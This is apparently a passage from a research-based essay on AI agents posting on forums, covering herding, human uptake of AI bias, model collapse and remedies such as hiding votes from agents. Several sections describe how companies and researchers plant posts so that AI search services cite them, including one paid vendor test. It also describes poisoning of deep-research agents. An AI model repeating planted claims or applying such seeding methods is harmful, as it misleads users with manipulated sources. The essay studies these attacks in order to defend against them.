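The evidence that mixing people and agents caused this is weak. Gaubert and colleagues ran the human-only and mixed networks once each. They ran the agent-only network 21 times, and judging by the reported interval around its average, single runs typically differed from that average by about 0.3. If networks with people vary as much, the gap of 0.25 between the mixed and human-only networks could easily be due to chance.

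The instructions also encouraged agreement, since participants had to choose the answer their group would most likely agree with. When agents gave their own opinion instead, polarisation in agent-only networks ended at 0.57 rather than 0.36.

Even a reliable fall in polarisation wouldn't show that judgment had improved. A network with 18 statements for yes, 7 neutral and none for no has a polarisation of 0.20, and so does one with 18 for no, 7 neutral and none for yes. At most one of these can be close to the truth, and polarisation can't be used to tell which. In the mixed network, the "no" statements disappeared altogether, which is an improvement if they were wrong but a loss if they contained a sound objection.

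Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) found in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* that agents converged more easily when they often met others with different views, and that the result depended heavily on the model. Their agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. Because this question has no agreed answer, convergence can show the effects of who met whom and which model they used, but not who was right.

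To tell better judgment from mere agreement, a forum can track accuracy, measured as described earlier, alongside the spread of opinions.

### People can pick up an AI's bias

Human members can correct agents only if they keep their own judgment. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which people who interacted with a biased AI became more biased themselves. The effect was larger than in interactions between people, partly because the AI systems exaggerated biases.

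The other part of the explanation is how people see AI. Participants were less likely to follow the same judgments when researchers said the judgments came from another person, according to The Debrief. On a forum, an AI label could therefore increase an agent's influence on questions where members expect machines to be accurate. The labels are still worth having for the reasons given earlier, but they may not make people more sceptical.

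The Debrief quotes Glickman as saying that accurate AI systems also improved people's judgments. The experiments used controlled tasks, so they don't show how much bias people would pick up from agents' posts in a thread with many other posts. Still, given the results, it is risky to count human votes as fully independent once members have read what agents think.

### How posts return through chatbots

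Many chatbots search the web before they answer, then summarise some of the pages they find. If an agent posts one of these answers on a forum, a later search may return that post as another source. The claim then appears to have more support, although nobody has checked it again.

In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) examined how Reddit Answers, Reddit's own AI search, selects comments. They submitted 10,000 questions three times each and compared the answers with 14.68 million comments from the threads it had retrieved. The system strongly favoured comments that were already prominent. It was less likely to select personal experience than formal advice, and its summaries removed much of the first-person wording. A few early votes from agents could therefore influence both readers of the thread and people who see only the summary, which lacks the details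 that would help them judge it.

AI chatbots already cite some AI-written text. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. A text detector classed about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. These sources aren't necessarily false, and the study didn't trace whether their content came from other AI answers.

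*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) found that posts on platforms such as Reddit and YouTube made up 16.7 to 23.4% of the pages that three AI research systems retrieved. Reddit supplied more than half of those pages, or between 9 and 17% of all pages retrieved.

### Planting posts for chatbots to quote

Bloomberg describes brands that post stealth marketing on Reddit so that chatbots will mention them, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation (GEO). OpenAI and Google both have deals to use Reddit's content.

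Moderators of r/biohackers, a community about supplements and experimental treatments, said that companies selling peptides and hormone therapy were planting posts there to influence AI answers. The moderators banned new posts on both subjects (404 Media, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, 2026). Members with honest questions about these treatments lost a place to ask them, even if the planted posts had never persuaded anyone.

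Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, tested whether they could get AI search services to cite planted posts. They invented a concept and published posts about it on sites that these services often cite, using distinctive phrases so that they could recognise their own text. Eight of ten services cited the posts within seven days. In tests on other obscure topics, the choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. One article on a favoured site had more effect than 20 posts on less favoured ones, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog went uncited for a week.

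The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic. The vendor published 13 posts in 28 minutes, and one AI search service cited one of them within an hour. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed. Invented topics are also the easiest case, because nothing else online contradicts the posts. Answers about a well-known boiler would be harder to influence than answers about a boiler released last week.

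States may be using the same weakness. The Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, appears to target AI systems, because it publishes millions of articles that very few people read. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues found that four chatbots repeated false claims in only 5% of answers and referred to the network's sites in 8%, mostly on subjects where better sources were scarce. NewsGuard's figure was higher partly because it built its questions around claims the network was spreading. Neither result proves that the operators meant to target AI systems.

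### What model collapse does and doesn't imply

Forum posts can also reach agents through their training data. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of models, each trained on text generated by the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and later models produced increasingly poor text, a process known as model collapse.

Model collapse depends on how much human text remains in the training data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares replacing the old data in each generation with adding to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data makes the error after n generations n times as large as after the first. If the original human data stay and each generation's output is added, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. New human text should reduce the error further.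 The growing share of AI text on the web therefore doesn't by itself make collapse inevitable.

But a model can avoid collapse and still spread a particular mistake. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) found that how much a bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs resemble samples from its training data. A model adds little bias if it repeats an error as often as the error appears in that data. If it gives the most common answer more often than the data does, that answer becomes still more common.

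Suppose 10% of people's posts about a boiler contain a certain error, and agents repeat it 1.2 times as often as it appeared in the previous year's posts. If agents write a share a of all posts and x is the current share of posts with the error, next year's share is

(1 − a) × 10% + a × 1.2 × x

The error settles at about 11% if agents write 30% of posts, and at about 19% if they write 70%. If they write more than 83%, it keeps growing until nearly every agent post contains it. Fresh human text therefore limits the error but doesn't remove it. The example assumes that people never pick up the error from agents, but experiments by Glickman and Sharot cast doubt on that.

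### Remedies and their evidence

None of the experiments behind these remedies took place on a live forum with AI agents.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | Tested with |
|---|---|---|
| Hide votes and other answers until an agent has answered | Visible counts moved all 13 models away from their independent choices | Agents |
| Show agents posts in random order | Sorting by count increased divergence in 12 of 13 models | Agents |
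| Have agents read more of the options | Reading 12 songs instead of four reduced herding | Agents |
| Mix models | Two models together beat either alone in the word game | Agents |
| Show a more representative sample of opinions | Less amplification of bias in two experiments | People |
| Leave agents' votes out of rankings | No direct test | Nobody |
| Record where a claim came from | Distinctive phrases let researchers trace posts into chatbots' answers, but nobody tested whether records reduce copying | AI search services |

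Hiding the votes has the strongest support. The forum can send an agent the question alone, store its answer privately, and only then show it the thread. Earlier answers must be hidden too, because ten comments that give the same answer reveal the majority view. If the agent's answer only repeats an existing one, the agent can then withdraw it to avoid filling the thread with duplicates, and the forum still has a record of the agent's independent judgment.

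Telling an agent to ignore the majority is less promising than having it answer before it reads other agents' responses. Hashemi and colleagues cite a study of 23 models in which measures that helped models resist wrong peers generally also made them less likely to accept correct ones. An agent that answers first can still learn from a good argument when it reads the other responses.

Random order matters most when agents read only part of a thread. The forum can send agents a random order through its official interface and still show people a list sorted by votes. But if agents can see the vote counts, they will still herd, as they did under weak influence.

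A forum that runs its own agents can easily mix models, but it has little control over which models outside operators use. Mixing models also has limited benefit because different models share many errors, as the correlations given earlier show. Hiding votes doesn't prevent these shared errors either.

In *Resampling reduces bias amplification in experimental social networks*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2023) adjusted which opinions human participants saw so that the selection better represented the wider population. This reduced bias amplification and kept the benefits of sharing information. A forum could do the same for an agent's feed, but it would need to estimate what the population thinks, and agents that post a lot could distort that estimate.

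Leaving agents' votes out of the ranking stops those votes from making an answer more visible and so drawing more votes to it. Suppose 30 people vote for one answer and 20 for another, and then 40 agents vote for the second because it was ahead early on. If all votes count, the second answer leads 60 to 30 and moves to the top, where more people see it and may vote for it. The first answer stays ahead if only human votes count. Agents that don't declare themselves would still affect the ranking, and agents could still influence human voters through their comments.

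Recording provenance, meaning where a claim came from, helps most with the slow loop. If five agents recommend the same repair and all got it from one post, readers should treat them as one source. Agents may invent sources, so their citations aren't enough. The forum can also record which posts it sent each agent before the agent answered, but that record won't include what the agent read elsewhere, such as a chatbot's summary of a planted post.

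A forum could test the first remedy by hiding votes and earlier answers from agents in a random half of its threads. It should use questions that an expert can settle later, and compare how often the answer with the most agent votes is right in each half. If that answer is right 60% of the time when agents can see votes and earlier answers, the forum needs about 360 questions in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70% when both are hidden.
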